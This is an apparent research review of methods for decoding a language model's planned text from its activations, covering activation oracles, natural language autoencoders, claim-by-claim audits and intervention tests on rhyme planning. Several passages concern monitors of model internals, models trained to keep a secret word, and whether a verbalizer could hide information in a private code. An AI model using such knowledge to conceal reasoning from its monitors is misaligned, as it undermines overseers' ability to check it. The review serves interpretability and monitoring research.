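A more capable decoder can infer more on its own. A large verbalizer that recovers the cable readings from the activation can compare them with the safety limit and report that the bridge is unsafe, whether or not the target had reached that conclusion. A linear probe can't do this reasoning, so its success is better evidence that the target had already done it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles trained narrowly on particular tasks often matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. A plan decoding study could include a probe for a few simple facts about the next paragraph, such as its subject, to check what the larger decoder adds.

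Greater size doesn't always help a decoder, though. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on whole activations. The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the activation's direction would be active. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100 at describing its own activations, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 33.8 and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1.

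Li, Guo and colleagues interpret this as a model having privileged access to its own internals. Some of the advantage may come from compatibility, since a model can use its own vectors without translation. The 70B model scored only 12.6 until they trained the map between the two models' vectors in a separate step first. Decoding across model families can fail completely for the same reason. When the other Li group trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations, its accuracy on currencies was zero, compared with 0.79 when Llama 3 read its own.

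### Questions that the earlier text doesn't answer

Another approach is to choose questions that a reader of the prefix would struggle to answer. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece of the target model's reasoning into an earlier and a later part, then write a question about the later part. They told Sonnet to make the question hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from the activations there. Training on these questions instead of the older set raised the average score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance.

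The method transfers directly to plans, but the questions Sonnet rates as hard to guess need checking. An experimenter can give each question and the earlier text to a text-only reader and discard the questions it answers correctly. One attempt per question is too few, because a reader with a 30% chance of answering correctly will fail 70% of the time, and the question will survive. If the same attempts are also used to measure the text-only baseline, the score on the surviving questions will be too low. Measuring the baseline with new attempts corrects this.

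Bauer and colleagues released AObench, a collection of tests, two of which are close to plan decoding. One involves predicting whether the model is about to revise its reasoning, and the other, predicting the answer it would give if interrupted. The researchers drew two warnings about measurement from working with the collection.

First, a decoder that leans towards one answer can have chance accuracy even when its scores are informative. On a test of whether a response was sycophantic (shaped to please the user), the original oracle tended to answer "No", and its accuracy was 0.50, no better than a coin toss. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The oracle ranked the cases well, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. A monitor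 would still need a cut-off, which the experimenter should set on separate examples.

Second, the result depends on how many activations the decoder receives. When the original oracle was asked to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to change course, it averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It matched a text-only copy of Qwen at about 20 activations and beat it at 50. Testing it on one activation would have been misleading because the reasons for a change of course are often spread over many tokens. But more activations also make inversion easier, as the BLEU scores of 13 and 95 show, so each setting needs its own text-based comparison.

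Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use* (2026) had already reported poor results on tests designed to defeat inversion. They gave a model puzzles with or without a crucial fact and found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in its reasoning either way. The oracle read the activations at those phrases. In 53 of the 54 cases, it gave the same answer for both versions when asked whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact. Bauer and colleagues blame the oracle's tendency to answer "No" for much of the weak performance on sycophancy, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured an AUC of only 0.60 there. Their test had just ten prompts of each kind and used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

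Holding nearby tokens constant is only a partial control. The activation at "No, because it's a" also reflects the preceding puzzle, so an oracle could pass by recovering that earlier text, or just the nearest part of it. In another experiment, Jakkli and colleagues edited a model's reasoning so that it would change course for a different reason, while the tokens the oracle read stayed the same. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its explanation, it was repeating a keyword from just before those tokens.

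### Controls for a plan decoder

The most important control is a text-only predictor as strong as the decoder. It should start from the same base model, train on the same number of examples with the same target texts, and write outputs of the same length, but receive the full prefix instead of activations. A model without this training is a poor substitute because it may score lower just for its style. Reporting a much stronger text-only model also helps, because it shows whether a more capable model can infer the information from the prefix when a smaller one can't.

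This baseline can replace the blank context in the normalised score. If a text-only predictor had reached a cosine of 0.50 on Pochinkov and colleagues' paragraphs, their linear map's normalised score would be (0.55 − 0.50) / (0.82 − 0.50), or 0.16, instead of 0.56.

A narrower test uses an inversion pipeline. The experimenter trains an inverter on the same layer and number of positions that the decoder reads, recovers the prefix as well as possible, and has the text-only predictor continue it. A decoder that beats this pipeline is using something the inverter loses, which could be a plan or a detail of the prefix that a better inverter would have kept. The recovered prefix also helps diagnose errors. If it puts the poetry conference in Cologne, the decoder's "Cologne" probably came from the same misreading.

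To test whether the decoded content is specific to this model, the experimenter can run a different model on the same prefix and decode its activations. If the resulting text matches the first model's continuation equally well, the decoded content probably reflects something that any model would extract from the prefix. The second model should be a fine-tuned copy of the first, since a decoder may fail on another model family's activations merely because they are incompatible with it.

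The strictest version uses only prefixes where the two models would continue differently. Li and colleagues suggest something similar for factual questions. For plans, it could work as follows:

1. Sample about ten continuations from each model for every prefix, and keep the prefixes where the two sets clearly differ.
2. Decode each model's activation at the end of the prefix.
3. Ask a judge which model's continuation each decoded text matches better, without revealing its source.

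A text-only reader sees the same prefix for both models, so it makes the same prediction for both. That prediction can be closer to only one of the two continuations, so the reader is right for one model and wrong for the other on every prefix. It scores exactly 50%, no matter how well it predicts. A decoder that only recovers the prefix from the activations, even perfectly, has the same limit. If the decoder picks the right model's continuation 65% of the time over enough prefixes, the activations supplied information that the prefix did not contain.

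If one copy always writes gloomy endings and the other always writes cheerful ones, a decoder could still pass by recognising the copy and adding its usual ending, without reading any plan for this paragraph. The differences between the copies should therefore vary from prefix to prefix. In one bridge story, the first copy might go on to the repairs and the second to the traffic, and in the next story they might swap.

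Finally, the decoder should run once with no activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the published abstract of the work by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends this as a standard check because it exposes answers that come from the decoder's own knowledge. On questions about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because its training had loosened its censorship.

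### When a text-only reader does equally well

A decoder and a text-only reader may tie because both reached the right answer, the decoder by reading a result in the activation and the text-only reader by working it out again. A tie therefore doesn't show that the decoder is wrong or that it inverted the text. Ties are especially likely when the text-only reader is a copy of the target, because it computes the same activations as it reads. Bauer and colleagues trained such a reader on the same task as their oracle, and it performed about as well, though they don't consider that early run strong evidence.

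They argue that oracles would still be useful even if the tie held on every task. A researcher may want to know whether a particular activation already contains the subject of the next paragraph, and a model that reads the whole prefix can't answer that. Auditors may also want to compare models that have read the same text. But the oracle would have no advantage as a monitor, since reading the text would work equally well. Bazzani and Mossing cite a test of predicting how edits to a prompt change a model's behaviour, which likewise showed no advantage over reading the transcript.

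Two methods with the same average accuracy can also be right on different examples. Suppose the decoder and the text-only reader each predict 40 of 100 paragraphs correctly. If they are the same 40, the decoder adds nothing. If the successes are independent, both are right on about 16 paragraphs and at least one is right on about 64. Using both could then help a monitor, but it would need a way to tell which one to believe when they disagree.

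The decoder may also fail to report what the activation contains. Bersia and Gaintseva expected an oracle to be better at finding a model's secret word if it was trained on a model with that secret. In their clearest case, a general oracle named the word 94% of the time, while an oracle trained on a model with the same secret named it 35% of the time. Linear probes could still find the word inside the second oracle, so the oracle had received the information but learned not to output it. A plan decoder trained on one model's text could likewise learn to omit whatever that model is always about to write.

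## Checking a decoded text claim by claim

A decoded paragraph often has the right subject but the wrong details. One overall score combines accuracy on both, so readers can't tell from it which parts of the text to believe. Scoring each claim separately shows where the errors are.

### Splitting and labelling

An evaluator, usually a language model, rewrites the decoded text as a list of short claims, each making a single statement. It then compares each claim with the reference text and labels it. A claim is supported if the reference states or clearly implies it, contradicted if the claim and the reference can't both be true, and unsupported if the reference doesn't show whether it's true.

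| Decoded text | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | The crossing shut | Supported |
| A | An inspection came before the closure | Supported |
| A | The inspection revealed damaged cables | Supported |
| B | Inspectors checked the cables | Supported |
| B | They found no cracks | Contradicted |
| B | The bridge stayed open on Monday | Contradicted |
| C | Bridges are built from steel cables | Unsupported |
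| C | Bridges need regular maintenance | Unsupported |

Scoring even this short example takes judgement. Decoded A says that "officials" shut the crossing, but the reference doesn't say who did. A strict evaluator would count that as a fourth, unsupported claim, while a lenient one would accept it as a fair inference. The table also omits Decoded B's reason for the bridge staying open, to avoid counting one error twice. A study should set rules for such cases in advance because they change the percentages.

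The share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted is 0% for A, 67% for B and 100% for C. B scores better than C on this measure, so a study should report contradicted claims separately, as in the judge's rubric.

The labels don't penalise omissions, so a decoded text that said only "Something closed" would have a perfect record. The evaluator should split the reference into claims too, and count how many of them the decoded text conveys.

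### Support in the prefix and in the later text

Most studies of verbalizers check claims against the prefix. That is the right test for a description of what the model has read, but a claim about a plan should be checked against what the model wrote afterwards. Suppose the prefix of the bridge story reported that engineers spent the weekend examining the cables.

| Claim in the decoded text | Prefix | Later text | Likely explanation |
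|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers worked over the weekend | Supported | Unsupported | The decoder recovered part of the prefix |
| The bridge closed | Unsupported | Supported | A plan, or a good guess from the prefix |
| The bridge stayed open | Unsupported | Contradicted | An error, or a plan the model abandoned |
| The mayor apologised | Unsupported | Unsupported | An invention, or something the model could have written but didn't |

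A study that checked only the prefix would count the first claim as a success and the correct prediction of the closure as a confabulation.

Bazzani and Mossing used both kinds of check. Their published accuracy figures cover only claims about the prefix, but in one training experiment a judge also compared claims about what would come next with four sampled continuations of up to 40 tokens each. That procedure would suit a plan decoder, provided the experimenter reports what share of the continuations supports each claim. Counting a claim as correct if any one of the four supports it would be too generous, because a claim that holds in only 20% of continuations would count as correct 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59). The experimenter also has to choose how far ahead to look, because a claim that is unsupported after 40 tokens may come true in the next sentence.

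### How a natural language autoencoder works

Much of the claim-level evidence comes from natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026. The method starts with three copies of a language model:

1. The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations.
2. The verbalizer receives a rescaled activation in its prompt, in place of a token, and writes four or five short passages describing it.
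3. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to reduce the average squared distance between the original activation h, scaled to length 1, and the rebuilt activation ĥ:

loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

The FVE follows from this loss and the average activation, h̄:

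FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)

If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.8 from h̄ and the loss is 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a token, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that helped the reconstructor, and the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the warm-start style.

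The loss doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. Descriptions often mention what the text is "expecting" next, but the verbalizer first learned to write such phrases during the warm start, from Claude's guesses about the text. An "expecting" phrase therefore may not describe anything the target model had planned.

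### Anthropic's claim audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check the claims in its descriptions. Claims about themes were the most reliable, at 64%, compared with 28% for claims about named entities and 24% for specific details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, the verbalizer described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

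They also ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims from the final token were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. This may be partly because claims about themes tend to stay the same from one token to the next and are more reliable anyway.

Deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was so noisy that the reconstructor provides only a weak check on any single claim.

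The verbalizer and reconstructor might also have developed a private code, with information hidden in the choice of words. If so, rewording a description would destroy that information and the FVE would fall sharply. But paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French all caused only small drops. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same with an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using a different model to reword the descriptions. The typical paraphrase moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as swapping in a description of another conversation did. But about one paraphrase in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in the wording showed which ones would.

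The plain-language summary, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. In its example, a description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. The summary also notes that claims about a model's internal reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text. Claims about plans fall in between, because readers can check them against the text the model later produces. The audit covered only claims about the prefix, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one planned rhyme separately by changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in its description.

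### Three judges with different information

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, separated the usefulness of a description from its truth. They used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges and gave each only the information it needed:

- The utility judge saw the description and a multiple-choice question, but not the source text.
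- The source-support judge saw the description and the source text. It split the description into claims, labelled them, and had to quote the source for every claim it called supported or contradicted.
- The writing judge saw only the description and looked for unclear wording, inconsistency and padding.

Hiding the source text from the utility judge prevents it from reading the right answer into a vague description. The utility questions covered properties of the source text, such as its topic or tense, and whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. In another task, the judge had to pick the true next 32 tokens from ten candidates, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

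The table shows the results for four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models.

| Target model | Picked the true continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description those claims take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

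In one example, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell in the source. In the description, a person revealed his real name, but the name appeared as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

Unlike the continuation test, which covers later text, the support labels cover only the source text. The source-support judge skipped all predictions about later text, so the 76% to 93% figure is not an error rate for plans, and Lek and colleagues didn't measure one. They also relied entirely on automated judges, although the audit of the Claude autoencoder also found that most specific details were false.

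Even so, the results are a strong reason for caution about identification tests, in which a judge or a score matches a decoded text to the right reference. Choosing one of ten candidates takes only about 3.3 bits of information, and getting the subject right can be enough. These descriptions also usually end with a comment on the last token of the prefix. If the prefix stops halfway through a word or phrase, grammar alone may rule out most of the candidates. A plan decoder could therefore identify the right continuation 99% of the time and still be wrong about most of what the continuation says. A useful control would be to give the judge only the last few words of the prefix.

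### Hard-negative separation

To test for finer information, Lek and colleagues paired source texts with similar wording and wrote a question that the two texts answered differently. For "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", the question could be who lent the book. The utility judge answered the question about the first text twice, once using that text's own description and once using the description of the other text, the hard negative. The score is:

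separation = log [ p(right answer, own description) / p(right answer, hard negative's description) ]

Suppose the judge gives "Alice" a probability of 0.8 with the right description and 0.2 with the wrong one. The separation is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39 nats. If both descriptions say only that somebody lent a book, both probabilities are 0.5 and the separation is zero.

Without a description, the judge's probability is also about 0.5, so the score has two parts. The right description adds log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and the wrong description adds log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. Lek and colleagues report these parts separately because a high total may mean that the right descriptions are helpful, the wrong ones are misleading, or both. In their own training runs, the right descriptions eventually contributed 0.31 to 0.49 nats and the wrong ones 0.91 to 1.86. Some imbalance is inevitable because, with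 two possible answers, the right description can add at most log 2, or 0.69, while the amount the wrong one can add has no limit.

The method would work for plans if the questions were about the later text. An experimenter could pair the bridge story with a similar one in which the bridge stays open, and ask the judge whether the bridge closes. Decoded A would raise the judge's probability of the right answer, Decoded B would lower it, and Decoded C would leave it about the same.

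### Why better reconstruction didn't mean fewer false claims

Lek and colleagues also trained autoencoders for three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful but contained more false claims and were less well written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant for the Claude autoencoders. The studies used different models and judges, so it isn't clear why they disagree, but neither found that training on reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful.

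Part of the problem may be that the standard loss doesn't reward the verbalizer for some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of north and south is zero, the same as the average of all four. The reconstructor's best single guess is still zero, so the description doesn't reduce the loss.

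Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from north or east, the description "north or south" is enough to identify north. With Flow-NLA, most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, but their share fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 81% to 73% for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Average usefulness changed little.

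When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly throughout training, false claims became less common, apparently because the descriptions grew vaguer. One source text was about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the accuracy-trained one wrote of a "likely university setting". Rewarding accuracy only during a short final phase of training improved accuracy with a smaller increase in vagueness. A study that reports the share of supported claims should therefore also report how many specific claims the decoder makes.

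### What FVE can show

The central argument of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) is that a good reconstruction proves only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, a library call number identifies a book without describing its contents. FVE is a comparison of vectors, so it doesn't measure whether the claims in a description are true.

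An experiment that Lek and colleagues cite shows that FVE can be a poor guide to whether a description is true. The experimenters trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One had the usual warm start, while the other learned from descriptions that Claude had written with instructions to make every statement false. After the warm start, the FVE was 0.61 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.33 for the other. Reinforcement learning raised these to 0.70 and 0.68. A judge that allowed partial credit then rated as true 0.7% of the second autoencoder's claims and 7.6% of the ordinary one's, down from 21% after the warm start.

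Even when Claude invented everything else in a description, it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on descriptions of the final token reached an FVE of 0.67, so this one correct detail may account for most of the score. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn to use.

The experiment covered one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters and used a fifth of the usual number of documents. It also compared an autoencoder whose descriptions were mostly false with one whose descriptions were almost entirely false. An autoencoder that produced true descriptions might reach a higher FVE than either, but nobody has trained one. The result still shows that an FVE of 0.7 is not evidence that a description is true.

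Denamganaï tested whether the reconstructor could tell a true description from a false one by having it turn each description into a vector and measuring how close that vector was to the real activation. Descriptions of the right conversation came closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. They came closer than near-copies with one altered claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time, and the 95% interval of 47% to 73% includes chance. On average, these false edits increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

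This result is weaker than it looks because the test covered 35 conversations and assumed that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder, probably the same one, were unsupported or contradicted. In many comparisons, the edit may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, and we couldn't expect any method to choose correctly between them. The experiment would be more informative if it used only claims that a separate judge had confirmed.

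*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) avoids that assumption by labeling each claim as true or false of its source and, separately, as grounded or not. A claim is grounded if reversing it makes the reconstruction worse, so a false claim can be grounded if it helps the reconstructor. Reversing the claim has to leave the rest of the description unchanged, because other changes can make the claim look several times more grounded than it is.

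### Agreement between repeated samples

A verbalizer samples its words, so running it again on the same activation can produce different claims. An experimenter can keep only the claims that most samples share. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports a test of this filter on models trained to keep a word secret. The oracle named the right word 46.6% of the time. Keeping an answer only when at least eight of ten samples agreed raised the accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. Correct answers fell to about 18% of all cases, so the filter discarded roughly three-fifths of them.

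That tradeoff may suit an auditor who wants a few reliable leads, but it suits a monitor less well, because a monitor that reports nothing in four cases out of five will miss most of what it is meant to detect.

Applying the filter to paragraphs takes more work because the samples will express the same claim in different words, so a judge would have to group equivalent claims before counting them. Agreement among samples also doesn't rule out an error that the decoder makes every time. If a decoder places every poetry conference in Cologne because of its training, ten samples will agree on Cologne. Running the decoder without an activation would expose this error.

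### Confidence and calibration

The share of samples that agree can also serve as a confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the decoder is right, so that about 80% of claims made with 80% confidence are correct. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways to get a confidence score from four oracles, again using secret words. They tested each method 6,000 times on each oracle.

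The table gives the range across the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement between 20 samples | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
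| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Scores for 20 listed words | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracles' own confidence ratings were uninformative. One oracle answered "100" almost every time, and another gave higher ratings on average for wrong answers than for correct ones. For free text, agreement between samples was the most dependable measure of confidence. Its calibration depends on the sampling temperature, because more random sampling lowers agreement. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature.

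Listing the 20 possible words and scoring each one worked best. When the oracles wrote freely, they often produced generic words such as "secret" or "password", which the list excluded. A plan decoder can't list every possible paragraph, but it could score a short list of subjects, or the two answers to a question such as whether the bridge closes. The list needs a "none of these" option, because otherwise the scores for the listed answers have to add up to 100% even if the real plan isn't among them.

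Calibration on secret words may not carry over to plans, where a claim can be partly right and the model may not have settled the detail yet. Testing this directly takes fairly little effort because the model writes the later text anyway. An experimenter can collect thousands of decoded claims, label them against that text, and see how often the claims with 80% agreement are right.

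## Interventions and predictions of behaviour

A claim in a decoded text can be specific, correct and drawn from the activation, yet describe something the model never used. An experimenter can check for this only by changing the activation, letting the model continue, and seeing whether the text changes as the claim implies.

### Why decodable content may go unused

A decoder needs only a correlation between the activation and the later text to predict that text. Suppose the activation before the bridge sentence encodes that the story is about a safety inspection. A probe could learn to predict the word "inspectors" from it. But the prefix also shows that the story is about an inspection, and the model can look back at the prefix when it reaches that word. Erasing the information from the recorded activation might then leave the sentence unchanged.

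A decoder can score well on regular text even when there is no plan to decode. A model counting in twos writes "10" because it has just written "8", whatever its activation at "4" represented. Standard contracts are predictable in much the same way.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans a word only if it has an internal representation of the word that meets two conditions:

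- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write the word at least two tokens later.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write preceding text that makes room for the word.

"The capital of Texas is Austin" could meet the first condition but not the second. A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the text in between doesn't depend on the planned word.

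To test both conditions, they gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected continuation is "an accountant". The model must write "a" or "an" before the noun, so a correct "an" suggests that it has already selected a noun. Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" on more than 80% of the prompts that needed it, and models between these sizes did so less often.

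Hanna and Ameisen then looked inside the models with transcoders, which are auxiliary models that re-express part of each layer's computation as a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they fed into features that promote "an". Two interventions tested whether the planned-word features mattered:

- Ablation: on prompts the model had answered correctly, they set these features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell, but only when that article was "an".
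- Amplification: on prompts the model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply where "an" was correct, even in the 4B and 8B models.

Neither intervention made much difference when the right answer was "a", probably because "a" is the more common article and the models default to it. As a control, the researchers repeated both interventions on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing random features occasionally did some harm, but amplifying them didn't help, so the improvement depended on which features they amplified.

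The "accountant" features might still have promoted "an" without an intermediate step that selects an article. When the researchers froze all the other features and repeated the interventions, the effects were much weaker, which suggests that the intermediate features matter.

Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. This is less plausible for a second task, in which four of five dogs left and the model had to write "there is 1". The larger models used "is" correctly. The small ones could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Some models that did badly still had features for the planned word, so a decoder might have reported a plan that was too weak to affect the preceding word.

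### Rhyming couplets

Couplets are a harder test because the planned word comes several words later. In the best-known example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found signs of "rabbit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those signs, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed along with the rhyme, which satisfies both conditions, but the evidence was a few examples from one closed model.

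Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in Qwen3. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of its couplets, but it generally showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Features that mark the approaching end of a line later became active and caused the model to look back at the first line for the rhyme sound.

The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The earlier words of the line often changed too. To test whether these changes made the new rhyme more likely, the researchers removed the last word and asked the model to supply it while still pushing it towards that rhyme. The model was no more likely to produce the rhyme after the altered line than after the original one.

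In a few couplets, the model did seem to plan a short distance ahead. For example, a "night" feature became active before the model wrote "in the night". Amplifying such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced phrases that suited the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the intended word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding text.

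Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. They took the average difference between activations for lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

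To test for backward planning, researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model complete the remaining text. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line, which had set the rhyme. When the second line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme, the models produced the new rhyme at similar rates.

The two studies probably disagree partly because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, which already pushed the model strongly towards the new rhyme, so they could have missed a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed that push, which makes their test more sensitive. But their steering may also have steered the model towards a topic. Lines that end in "light" and "night" tend to share topics as well as a rhyme, and the topic alone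 could make "golden" more likely. It therefore seems safer to conclude that small models shape a line towards its rhyme to some degree than that they choose a final word and work back from it.

### Probes for a whole response

Probe results can look like much stronger evidence of planning than they are. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict properties of a model's whole response from its activations at the end of the prompt. These properties included the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, the answer to a multiple-choice question, and which of four animals would appear in a story. The predictions were clearly better than chance, and many held up on a different dataset. Dong and colleagues took this as evidence that models plan part of the response as soon as they have read the prompt, but acknowledged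 that they had not tested whether the representations influence the text.

In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen ran that test for the animals. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. Their probes on Llama 3 8B reached an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7, about the same as the original probes. They then replaced the activations at the last token of one prompt, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The second prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

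They also argue that the text before the animal is named shows no sign of backward planning. For example, one model wrote that "a small, curious fox" darted into a garage, but "small" and "curious" could describe many other animals.

The swap left the earlier tokens of the story's first sentence unchanged, so the model could still have been using a plan stored there. But it shows that the last token had little influence on the choice of animal. A plan decoder that read "fox" from this token would have predicted the animal correctly, but in most cases it would not have read the information that determined the choice.

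### Where the model uses a plan

Ma and Rui call a position a planning site if changing its activation redirects the later text. By that test, the line break was a planning site only in Gemma-3-27B, although their probes could also read the rhyme there in other models.

In Gemma, changing the activation at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme up to about layer 30 of 62. After that, most of this influence shifted from the last word to the line break. The researchers traced the shift to five attention heads, components that copy information from one token to another. Giving only those heads the information for a different rhyme produced that rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when the researchers replaced the entire activation at the best layer. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

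They also checked whether general disruption could explain the new rhymes. Replacing the last word's activation with zeros, or with one from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the target rhyme.

The steering experiments by Maar and colleagues support the finding about position. Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. A paragraph or line break is a convenient place to read a plan, but many models may not use a plan from that position when generating text.

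Ma and Rui point out that a successful swap doesn't show that the model normally reads information at the line break, because that information might affect the text only when an experimenter inserts it.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

A natural language autoencoder allows a more direct test of decoded text, because its second model can turn an edited description back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the carrot couplet on Claude Opus 4.6:

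1. They decoded the activation at the line break. The description mentioned a rabbit several times.
2. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
3. They converted both versions into activations and subtracted the original from the edited one.
4. They added a scaled copy of the difference to the real activation at the line break and let Opus write the second line.

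When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and most lines ended in "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers report that the edit worked about half the time. Some of the other outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result shows that the edited words correspond to a direction in the activations that affects what Opus writes. The description also contained false details, but they appeared in both versions, so the subtraction should have largely cancelled them.

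The edit is weaker evidence that Opus was using a plan to write "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have promoted the word "mouse", which would probably have some effect whether or not the activation held a plan. If Opus had formed a new plan for the couplet, we would expect the new endings to rhyme with "grab it", but they don't. The example with "ferocious" gives little support for backward planning, because the word doesn't suit a mouse any better than a rabbit.

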